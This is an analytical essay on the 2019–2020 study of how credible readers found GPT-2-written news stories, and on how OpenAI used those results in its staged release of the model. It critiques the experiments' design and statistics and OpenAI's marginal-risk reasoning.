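# "All the News That's Fit to Fabricate": the GPT-2 credibility study and OpenAI's release decisions

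## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February to July 2019

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), by Sarah Kreps, R. Miles McCain and Miles Brundage, is a study of how credible readers find news stories written by GPT-2, a language model that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and McCain ran the first experiments while OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the larger versions of the model, which it had held back partly for fear that they would make fake news cheap to produce. OpenAI cited their results as a reason for caution in August 2019 and as a reason for full release that November.

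### What GPT-2 does

GPT-2 takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one word at a time. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them.) Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

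p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 chooses each word or word fragment partly at random, so the same prompt gives a different continuation every time, and a person can run the model repeatedly and keep the best result.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe training GPT-2 to predict the next word in about 8 million web pages. They collected the pages by following links from the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from its users. The training procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. When a prompt reads like the opening of a news report, the model tends to continue in the same style, with names, quotations and figures that may be made up.

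OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, usually measured by the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. The company later wrote in the notes to its code repository *gpt-2* that its first counts were wrong, which is why some documents from 2019 refer to a 117-million or 345-million-parameter model.

| Parameters | As first announced | Layers | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Released |
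|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 12 | 46.0% | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 345 million | 24 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 762 million | 36 | 60.1% | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 | 63.2% | November 2019 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. People score above 95%. The gains shrink as the model grows (9.5 points, then 4.6, then 3.1), although each step at least doubles the number of parameters. The score does not measure whether anyone believes a story, but the shrinking gains raise the question of how much more the largest model would help someone with bad intentions than the smaller ones already did.

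Publishing a model in full means publishing its weights, the file of trained parameter values. Anyone who downloads the file can run it on their own machines, copy it and train it further on other material, which researchers call fine-tuning. OpenAI, for instance, had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate new reviews by star rating and product category. A developer that learns of harm after publishing can stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies. Since it can release withheld weights at any time, a developer that is unsure of the risk has a reason to wait. That reason holds only if waiting does little harm and nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, two assumptions that critics of OpenAI would attack.

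### The announcement of 14 February

OpenAI explained its decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It expected the technology to be useful for writing assistants, dialogue, translation and speech recognition, but warned that people could also use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Because of these risks, OpenAI released only the smallest model, along with sampling code and the technical paper. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code.

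OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "This decision, as well as our discussion of it, is an experiment," and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped the decision would limit how many organisations could do so at first, allow more time for discussion, and set a precedent for the AI field, which, unlike biotechnology or computer security, had little practice in debating what to publish. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

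OpenAI's evidence for the danger consisted of samples of GPT-2's writing. In the best known, the prompt described scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it as a fluent news story. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had chosen the published samples by hand, though it thought them "not too unrepresentative". It said that getting a good sample took a few tries. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

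For GPT-2 to make disinformation cheaper, ordinary readers would have to find its text credible, and an operator would have to get such text with less labour than writing it takes. To do political harm, the text would also have to reach people and change what they thought or did. The samples were evidence only on the first condition, and that evidence rested on the judgement of OpenAI's staff, whose word was "reasonable". OpenAI published no measurement of how anyone else responded. Later that year, in its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had worried in February that GPT-2 could lower the cost of disinformation campaigns but was "unsure about how to best characterize such risks".

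### The dispute over withholding

AI researchers usually published their models in 2019, and many reacted badly to OpenAI's announcement. VentureBeat reported that month that some, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The press coverage strengthened this charge, because OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo and a batch of alarming stories appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* mocked those stories but called the embargo an ordinary practice. The embargo is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive, and the motive has no bearing on whether the text would deceive people.

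Hugh Zhang, a researcher in Stanford's language-processing group, made the fullest argument for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in The Gradient. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know about photo editing are protected by that knowledge. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few viewers knew this was possible, whereas Photoshop, which any schoolchild can use, has done little damage to a public that has heard of it. By this reasoning, the safest course was to make the power of GPT-2 as widely known as possible.

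Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted the comparison between pictures and text, because pictures mostly support what people tell one another in words, and a reader who learns to distrust text has little left to rely on. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In an earlier campaign, fake comments sent to the US communications regulator opposing net neutrality had been detectable because their wording was nearly identical. A language model could produce large numbers of short comments that were all worded differently.

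They also disagreed about how good the text was. Zhang pointed out that the unicorn story gives the animals a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next, and that a nonsensical prompt hides nonsense in the continuation. He thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. He corrected part of his argument after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected outputs; the right ones were much closer in quality to the selected samples. Zelikman thought coherence mattered less than Zhang supposed, since fake news had never needed to be consistent so long as it roughly repeated its headline. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder wrote in his newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that the samples looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating". Neither side had any data on how hard readers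 concentrate on a news story or whether they hold a slip like the four horns against it.

The critics had a stronger case on replication. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would have cost roughly $50,000 at the time, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors for about $20,000, plus the cost of mistakes. Students and small organisations could not afford such sums, but a government that wanted to sway an election could, and Howard considered governments of this kind the most likely serious abusers.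 His figures fit a complaint by Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, that withholding the model hurt the researchers with the least resources and did little to stop malicious ones.

Zelikman granted most of this and expected a copy online within a few months, but he thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers some chance to respond. Independent programmers published a copy that August. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, also thought withholding the model made sense, according to a news story excerpted in Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing*. OpenAI had thanked him for comments on a draft of its announcement. Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model. He compared immediate release to a "zero-day" in computer security, where someone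 reveals a flaw before anybody can prepare for it, and he did not want that to become the norm in AI. But he also believed that the best defence against machine-written propaganda would come from many people working with the same tools.

The two camps disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed itself to a release date. Zelikman wanted non-profit institutions to have the model under contract for defined research. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI had already said in February that the company was considering access for vetted partners. They defended the decision to withhold the model on the grounds that they were not highly confident its good uses would outweigh the bad.

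### Staged release and the research partners

In May 2019 OpenAI updated its original announcement and adopted two mechanisms, staged release and partner access. Staged release meant publishing the models from smallest to largest over time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Partner access allowed selected outside researchers to work with models that the public did not have. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model immediately and offered the two larger ones to partners. It also published about 250,000 sample outputs for each combination of model and sampling setting, so that people without the weights could study bias and detection.

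OpenAI judged the misuse risk of the 355-million model to be higher than that of the smallest and "substantially lower" than that of the largest, and it believed that many others could already train something comparable. It listed these factors in the decision:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model
- the part that people play in producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon
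- evidence of actual use, with experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- proofs of concept, such as the generator of Amazon reviews
- the strength of demand for beneficial uses
- the views of experts and other interested parties

The list is sensible, but it has no weights or thresholds, so a reader cannot tell what finding would have stopped the release. OpenAI also said that it remained uncertain about some of the items. The first two items could at least be measured, by showing readers text from models of different sizes, with and without a person selecting the best attempts, and seeing whether the ratings change.

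The update did not name the partners, but Solaiman and colleagues later identified four. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation generated by language models, and Kreps and McCain's experiments were part of this work. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", prompts meant to reveal a model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after the model was fine-tuned on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one language model worked on another.

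Partners signed an agreement whose general terms OpenAI published. They could use the model only for approved research, reported progress every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The company therefore had some control over evidence relevant to its own release decision. Kreps and colleagues disclose in their article that they received early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for OpenAI. They also state that Kreps paid for the research from her personal research funds, and they deposited their data and code so that others can recheck the analysis.

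### How a survey experiment works

The Cornell work consisted of survey experiments, in which researchers divide respondents into groups at random, show each group a different version of some material and ask everyone the same questions. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes a typical series of five studies, in which over 15,000 American adults were randomly assigned to learn of a scandal involving either a Democrat or a Republican. Because the groups differ in age, politics or reading habits only by chance, a difference between their average answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the material.

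A 95% confidence interval expresses how much room luck leaves. It is a range of values compatible with the data, built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, of whom shares p₁ and p₂ call a story credible, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If 70% of 200 readers believe a human-written article and 60% of another 200 believe a machine-written one, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 19.3 points. With 50 readers in each group and the same percentages, the interval is about −9 to 29. Because this interval includes both zero and large gaps such as 25 points, the smaller experiment would not show whether readers trust the human article more or trust the two equally. Adding readers narrows the interval but does not fix the problem of having too few articles.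 If each group reads a single story, the experiment compares only those two stories, and a different pair might give the opposite result.

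## Tests with hand-picked articles and the August 2019 release

### The Foreign Affairs pilot

Kreps and McCain published their first results in the magazine Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2019. In the article, reprinted in Al Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, they imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the opening of a news story, including the false claim. GPT-2 then writes the rest, adding the quotations and details that make a report look real. The generated text only has to be good enough that the reader keeps believing the opening.

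The researchers took a New York Times report from May 2019 about the Wise Honest, a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized for exporting coal in breach of sanctions. They gave the report's first two paragraphs to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, then the largest the public could download, and had it write 20 continuations. They kept the three that seemed most convincing. They then surveyed about 500 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Everyone read the two opening paragraphs, followed by either the rest of the real article or one of the three GPT-2 texts, so each version had about 125 readers.

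Of those who read the real Times article, 83% judged it credible, compared with between 58% and 72% for the three GPT-2 versions. The best GPT-2 text scored 11 points below the Times article (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 21), and the worst scored 25 points below it (roughly 14 to 36). The 14-point gap between these two GPT-2 texts was larger than the gap between the best one and the Times article, even though both came from the same model, covered the same subject and were picked for quality. Solaiman and colleagues report an average of about 66% across all three texts, which is a fairer measure of the model than its best result.

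Respondents also said whether they would share the story on social media. About a quarter of those who read the Times story said they would, and the proportion was not significantly different among those who read the least credible GPT-2 text.

The three machine-written texts, which Kreps and colleagues print in the appendix to their later study, are poor. In one, the North Korean leader looks forward to "comprehensive sports management restoration along the iron road". Another says that DPRK, the abbreviation of the country's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The appendix lists this mistake, along with a reference to Congressman Ted Lieu as chairman of a nonexistent committee, as an example of the obvious errors for which the researchers discarded stories. Yet both mistakes appear in stories that respondents read. Either the researchers filtered less strictly than they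 describe, or the 20 attempts did not include three cleaner stories.

Zhang and Zelikman had argued in February about whether readers would notice slips like the unicorns' four horns. The results were some evidence for Zelikman's view, since a majority called even the weakest of these texts credible. Kreps and McCain later wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that readers could point to grammatical and factual errors in a machine-written story and still conclude it was authentic.

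The researchers picked the texts by hand, arguing that a real campaign would do the same because the public model could not write coherently every time. That is reasonable, but it means the percentages describe GPT-2 together with a human editor. Editing also takes time, since someone who keeps three stories out of 20 has to read almost seven for each one used. This is probably still quicker than writing the stories, though Kreps and McCain did not time it.

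### The larger models

The pilot became the first stage of Experiment 1 in the published study. As OpenAI's research partners, Kreps and McCain could also use the two models that the public did not yet have. They again generated 20 texts with each model and kept the best, this time four, judging them by grammar and spelling, by whether named people had their correct titles, and by whether the story stayed on its subject. Half of these texts continued only the first sentence of the Times report, so that GPT-2 wrote more of what the respondent read. The other half had the same opening as in the pilot. (Kreps and colleagues call it a two-sentence prompt, although it contains three sentences.)

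| Text | Versions shown | Readers per version | Judged credible | Compared with the Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times article | 1 | about 125 | 83% | – |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 3 | about 125 | about 66% | lower |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 4 | about 100 | about 75% | no clear difference; one text scored higher |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 4 | about 100 | about 75% | no clear difference |

The percentages for the Times come from the pilot, and the percentages for the models come from Solaiman and colleagues, who give a single figure of around 75% for the two larger models. The smallest model did worse even though all its texts had the longer genuine opening, which should have helped. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters seems to have made a real difference to the best texts, but doubling the size again had no visible effect.

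The finding that the larger models "matched" the Times is weaker than it sounds. Each machine-written text had about 100 readers, so the confidence interval on a comparison with the Times extends about 11 points either way. A text that was truly 8 points less credible than the original would usually have shown no statistically significant difference. The comparison also included eight texts by the larger models, so one high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 could write more credible text than the newspaper.

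It is also unclear which readers of the Times article the researchers used for comparison. The appendix lists the original article only in the first stage and describes four groups of 100 in each later stage. But it reports more than 500 respondents in each of those later stages, enough for a fifth group that may have read the Times article again. If there was no such group, the researchers compared people surveyed weeks apart, without the random assignment that makes a survey experiment trustworthy.

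The dates conflict too. The appendix dates the test of the 774-million-parameter model to 9 September 2019 in one place and 10 August in another. The earlier date must be closer to correct, because OpenAI reported the result in August. The company therefore had results for all three sizes when it made its next decision.

### Credibility, detection and belief

Kreps and colleagues asked people how credible the news story was, and nothing in the question suggested that a machine might have written it. Yet in the abstract of the published article, they conclude that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". Credibility ratings don't measure that ability, because a reader can suspect that a machine wrote a story and still find it credible. Readers can also doubt a story that they believe a person wrote. The 17% who did not find the Times article credible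 are much more likely to have distrusted the paper or the story than to have thought a machine wrote it.

A preprint by Kreps and colleagues called Experiment 1 a test of "human detection". The published abstract accurately calls it a study of "human perceptions", but still concludes that people largely cannot distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. That conclusion does not fit the smallest model, whose texts readers rated as much less credible than the Times article.

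The conclusion may still be true of the larger models. Testing it requires showing people a mixture of human and machine text and asking which is which, so that guessing gives 50%. Solaiman and colleagues cite one such test from 2019, by Gehrmann and colleagues, in which untrained people were right 54% of the time without help and 72% with a program that highlighted improbable words. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to judge separately whether a person or a machine had written a news text and whether the news was legitimate or fake. The machine text came from six more recent models, and participants could not reliably identify it. These results support Kreps and colleagues' claim about detection better than their own experiment does.

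A bigger problem for the disinformation scenario is that the ship story was true. The United States had seized the Wise Honest, newspapers had reported it, and every respondent began by reading the Times's own account. Readers who called the story credible may only have recognised real news, or trusted the two well-written opening paragraphs enough to overlook the nonsense that followed. In the campaign that Kreps and McCain imagined, the opening itself would be false. To test that, they would have had to invent an event, have GPT-2 write the body of the story, and ask readers afterwards whether the event had happened.

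The second possibility would be useful to a propagandist, but it leaves unclear how much GPT-2 contributed. A group that read only the opening paragraphs would have helped to clarify this. If 70% of them had found the fragment credible, GPT-2's text would have added nothing. The experiment shows that several hundred words of GPT-2's prose did not destroy most readers' confidence in a sound opening, but it does not show whether the same prose could support a false one.

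### OpenAI releases the 774-million model

In August 2019 OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter model, the third step in its staged release. One of the findings listed in its announcement was that "Humans can be convinced by synthetic text". The announcement cited Kreps and McCain's pilot, in which 72% of one group judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for the Times. It also cited work by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, whose news-writing model Grover could produce propaganda that readers found more plausible than human-written propaganda. OpenAI said these results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

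The 72% was the highest score among three texts, which had been picked as the best of 20. OpenAI said in a footnote that a person had selected the samples, and a careful reader could infer from the phrase "in one cohort" that there were other cohorts. But the average of 66% appeared only in the longer report by Solaiman and colleagues that accompanied the announcement.

The choice of model is odder than the choice of number. The pilot had used the 355-million model, which had been public since May, so OpenAI's August decision could not restrict access to it. The longer report had the relevant comparison. Hand-picked texts from that model were about 66% credible, and those from the 774-million model, which OpenAI was about to release, were about 75% credible. Taken at face value, these figures were a reason to hesitate over releasing the 774-million model. They were also a reason to think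 that withholding the 1.5-billion model after that release would protect readers very little, since its best texts were no more credible.

OpenAI released the model for other reasons. Solaiman and colleagues gave three: the company had found little sign of misuse, it had seen a range of beneficial uses, and its work with partners and others on publication norms had gone well. The uses included completing programmers' code, correcting grammar and, as a proof of concept, answering medical questions. OpenAI had watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and found people talking about misusing GPT-2. Most of this talk came just after the February publicity and showed little technical understanding, and it had died down by mid-May.

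This was decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about governments and other well-funded groups, which do not plan their operations on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not monitor these groups well. Howard had worried about them most, and they could best afford to copy the model anyway. OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly less skilled and less well-resourced abusers.

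Replication by other groups had reduced the value of delaying the release. OpenAI said that since February it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That August, Nvidia trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

One of OpenAI's findings was a reason not to rely on software to catch machine-written text. Detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s in percent, and OpenAI thought a platform would need 99.9% or more. Accuracy must be that high because people write most of the text on a platform. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human-written articles, so people wrote about five in six of the articles it flags.

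OpenAI did not explain how it had weighed these considerations. The credibility results had made it more cautious in general, but it still released the 774-million-parameter model. It planned to publish the 1.5-billion-parameter model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller model gave it reason not to.

Press coverage blurred the evidence further. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported the Cornell result as a finding that readers believed GPT-2's texts "to be genuine news articles" nearly as often as those of the Times. Researchers quoted in the story disagreed about the release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate GPT-2, said that withholding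 it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release would not do much good because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

### Experiment 2: partisanship, warnings and opinions

Kreps and McCain introduced their pilot as a test of whether machine-written disinformation could sway opinion. They asked respondents what they thought of North Korea, but in their Foreign Affairs article they reported only the results on credibility and sharing. Experiment 2 addressed opinion more directly. The researchers ran it in September 2019, after OpenAI's August release, and reported it in 2020.

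The subject was immigration, on which Americans have strong, partisan views. The researchers took three news reports about caravans of Central American migrants, one each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press news agency and the right-leaning Fox News. They gave the first sentence of each report to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, generated 20 texts, had two people rank them for quality, and used the one with the best combined ranking. Each of the 1,506 respondents read one story in a 3 × 3 design. The three versions for each outlet were the original, the GPT-2 text, and the GPT-2 text under a warning, and about 167 people read each of the nine combinations.

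Nobody told the respondents which outlet a story came from, but they still responded to its slant. In a summary for the American Political Science Association, Kreps and colleagues report that Democrats found the original Huffington Post story the most credible and Republicans the original Fox story. The warning lowered both parties' ratings of the machine-written Huffington Post story. It did not change Democrats' opinion of the Fox-based text, which was already low.

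The researchers concluded that Republicans were more receptive to the warning when it appeared above a story that did not suit their politics. But the experiment was small for this comparison, because Republicans made up only 28% of the sample, or about 47 per version, compared with about 78 Democrats. If about half of each 47-person group calls a story credible, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 20 percentage points either way. The warning could therefore have lowered Republicans' trust in the Fox-based text by 10 or 15 points without the experiment detecting it.

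The warning, whose wording is given in the appendix, covered much more than AI. It said that the article might be false or misleading, that its purpose might be to make readers angry, and that it might contain "doctored images, false attributions, decontextualized statements, and AI-generated content". The experiment therefore cannot show the effect of a label saying only that a machine wrote the text. No one read an original news story with the warning attached. The warning might have lowered trust in true reports just as much, which would make it a poor remedy for fake ones.

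The story people read had no detectable effect on their views about whether to increase or reduce immigration, or on their support for a wall on the Mexican border. Kreps and colleagues wrote in their summary that sounding credible "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation".

This result is an important qualification to the pilot's closing warning that foreign governments would be able to influence people quickly and cheaply. But the experiment was a limited test of persuasion. Every respondent read a story about migrants and gave their views on immigration only afterward, so the experiment could not have detected a shift in opinion that was equal across all nine versions. With about 167 people per version, it could also have missed differences of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread). The human-written stories changed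 opinion no more than GPT-2's did, so the result may reflect how little a single article changes views on a subject where most people have made up their minds.

Propaganda may also work without changing anyone's mind. Kreps and McCain pointed out in Brookings that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts during the 2016 election, had tried to harden existing divisions. They added that a flood of unreliable text might lead people to stop listening. A test in which people read one story once cannot measure either effect.

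## The automated test and the release of the full model, November 2019

In their first tests, Kreps and McCain used only the best few of 20 texts from each model. Picking by hand can make a weak model look like a strong one. Suppose one model writes a convincing story in 30% of attempts and another in 60%. Over 20 attempts, the weaker model still has about an 89% chance of producing at least four convincing stories. An editor who keeps four from each model will usually have two equally good sets, and readers who see only these cannot tell that one model succeeds twice as often. That difference matters to someone who wants thousands of articles and has no time to read them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in November 2019 that the earlier hand-picking had "masked some of the differences" further down the range of quality.

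### Experiment 3

In October 2019 Kreps and McCain tested automated output, which no person had selected. OpenAI had the 355-million, 774-million and 1.5-billion models write 300 stories each, all continuing the first sentence of the same New York Times report on the seized North Korean ship. The researchers ran the stories through StoryCleaner, a short program printed in their *Appendix* (2020). It deletes short lines about advertisements and any line that mentions a newsletter, signing up or subscribing. It also removes everything after the model's end marker, and the last paragraph if it breaks off in mid-sentence. It does not check facts, grammar or sense, and it does not reject any story outright.

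The researchers randomly selected 200 of each model's 300 stories and recruited about 200 people per model through Mechanical Turk. Each person followed a link, read one story and came back to answer questions. Almost everyone read a different story, so one unusually credible story could hardly change a model's average, whereas it could in the earlier tests. All the stories were still generated from the same sentence about one real event. Nobody read the original Times article, so the experiment compares sizes of GPT-2 only with one another.

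Respondents rated how believable the story was, how accurate it was and how clearly it explained the event, each on a four-point scale with 4 as the best rating. The researchers added the three ratings and scaled the total to run from 1 to 10. Three such ratings add up to between 3 and 12, so the scaling amounts to subtracting 2:

credibility index = believable + accurate + clear − 2

Someone who answers "somewhat" (3 points) to all three questions gives the story a 7. To check that combining the ratings made sense, Kreps and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different questions move together and has a maximum of 1. Alpha was between 0.80 and 0.84, high enough to justify adding the ratings together. It also suggests that readers who liked a story rated it higher on every question, including accuracy, which few of them could have checked.

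These are the results that Kreps and McCain gave OpenAI in October:

| Parameters | Date of survey | Respondents | Mean credibility index | Average answer per question (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 16 October | 203 | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 16 October | 199 | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 17 October | 207 | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The average answers for the smallest and largest of these models differ by a little over a quarter of the distance between "not very" and "somewhat". Even unedited text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged almost exactly "somewhat".

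The survey also asked people what they had in mind when they judged the story's credibility. Some had noticed GPT-2's errors. One reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter model complained that it had the United States and North Korea "fighting 2 long and bitter nuclear wars", and a reader of the 774-million model noticed that the United States had no seat on the UN Security Council in the story. Others had reasons outside the text to believe what they read. "All bets are off with Trump as president," wrote someone who had read a story by the largest model. Another remembered hearing about the missile launches and was unsure only whether the ambassador's name was right.

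Solaiman and colleagues report many cases of people explaining away inaccuracies like this. They add that accuracy ratings varied more between model sizes than the other two ratings did, and that readers cared more about believability than accuracy, which would explain why the overall scores were so close. The explanation is plausible, but the October report includes only 21 selected comments from about 600 people, so we can't tell from it how common the habit was. Several respondents suspected fake news, and none wrote that the story had no human author. But nobody had asked them who or what wrote it, so the fact that they didn't mention it is weak evidence that they could not have guessed.

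### "More inclined to release"

OpenAI published the weights of the 1.5-billion model in November 2019. In its announcement, it listed the three means, called 6.91 "marginally greater" than 6.72, and said these results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model." In August it had cited the same researchers' work as a reason for caution. The two statements are compatible because in August OpenAI was considering how credible people found GPT-2 at all, and in November how much credibility the last increase in size had added.

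The November reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. The 774-million model is already public, and OpenAI cannot recall it.
2. Readers find the 1.5-billion model's text hardly more credible than the 774-million model's.
3. The harm a model can do depends mainly on how credible its text is.
4. So releasing the 1.5-billion model adds little risk.

This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available tools. It depends on the premise about harm, which OpenAI did not state and which is doubtful. Two models can write equally credible news stories and still differ in how well they write phishing emails, how easily someone can fine-tune them, or how hard their text is to detect. In OpenAI's own tests, when the models sampled freely from their whole vocabulary, a simple classifier distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88%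 accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two language models with different strengths.

Solaiman and colleagues expected larger models to bring further benefits, but did not explain why the extra parameters would help honest users more than dishonest ones. The extra parameters may well help honest users more, since a programmer who wants working code gains from accuracy in a way that a propagandist does not, but OpenAI had not measured this either.

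### How small was the last step?

Experiment 3 could test only the premise about credibility. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers made the calculations below, which use the researchers' figures.

In the published paper, mean credibility rises by 0.21 from the 774-million to the 1.5-billion model (0.19 using the October means). The intervals around the two means imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.58 for this difference. The largest model may therefore have been slightly less credible than the 774-million model, or more credible by nearly as much as the 0.65 that separated the two smaller models in October, which Kreps and McCain described as a significant difference. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to wait if credibility rose by half a point, it could not have determined from these results whether the rise was that large.

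The number of readers needed to detect a difference d between two groups is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

per group, for a test that finds the difference 80% of the time. Here σ is the standard deviation of the index, about 1.94 according to the reliability figures in the *Appendix*. For a difference of 0.21, this gives about 1,300 readers per model. With 200 readers per model, the test had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting such a difference, and the difference would have had to be about 0.54 to give it an 80% chance. Kreps and McCain wrote in October that the difference between the two largest models would presumably become statistically significant with more respondents. They seem to have believed that it was real and small, which is a reasonable reading of the averages, but a sample of this size could not establish that it was small.

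Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that the Cornell research had highlighted "diminishing returns to larger models". That would require a larger gain between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. In October the first gain was larger by 0.46 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so the returns may not have been diminishing.

The researchers also claimed that the largest model's best stories were better than those of the 774-million model. The largest model's stories received an index of 9 or 10 from 38 readers, against 28 for the smaller model. If those rates held, an editor looking for stories of that standard would have to read about five by the largest model for each one kept, and about seven by the smaller. That would save a propagandist a meaningful amount of work, but the gap of 5 percentage points has a confidence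 interval of about −2 to 12, which includes zero.

All these intervals assume that the researchers assigned people to the models at random, but they surveyed people about one model after another, beginning with the smallest. A difference between models could therefore partly reflect who was using Mechanical Turk at the time. The distortion is probably minor, because the groups were fairly similar and the surveys took place within two days. The share of college graduates rose from 58% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. Graduates had been somewhat less credulous in Experiment 2, so this would, if anything, have lowered the largest model's score. But a minor distortion matters more when the difference of interest is only 0.2.

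The choice of baseline matters as much as the statistics. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million model, which it had released in August. In the October figures, the full model scored 0.84 points higher (with an interval of about 0.46 to 1.22) than the 355-million model, the largest the public could download before August. OpenAI released the two larger models in turn and judged the the second release only by what it added to the first. A developer that released five models in a row, each 0.2 points more credible than the last, would raise credibility by a full point without any single release looking risky.

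The August release was irreversible, so the only risk left to decide on in November was what the full model would add. This reasoning holds for the November decision alone, but it does not justify staged release as a policy, because each of OpenAI's releases raises the baseline for judging the next. A limit on the total rise in risk since February would have dealt with this, but OpenAI had not set one.

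### The changed figure for the smallest model

In the paper published in November 2020, Kreps and colleagues give the 355-million-parameter model a mean of 6.65, up from 6.07 in the October report. With the revised mean, the three models' means are no longer statistically distinguishable. The increases from each model to the next larger one become 0.07 and 0.21, so the pattern of diminishing returns disappears.

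The new figure fits OpenAI's claim that size adds little to credibility, since even the model from May now scores almost as well as the full one. But it also removes the only sign that the test could detect a difference between model sizes. The models may be equally credible, or the test may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart.

Kreps and colleagues still report that the smallest model's scores have a different distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of readers at or below a given score. In the *Appendix*, that gap is 61 percentage points between the 355-million and 774-million models, and 5 points between the 774-million and 1.5-billion models.

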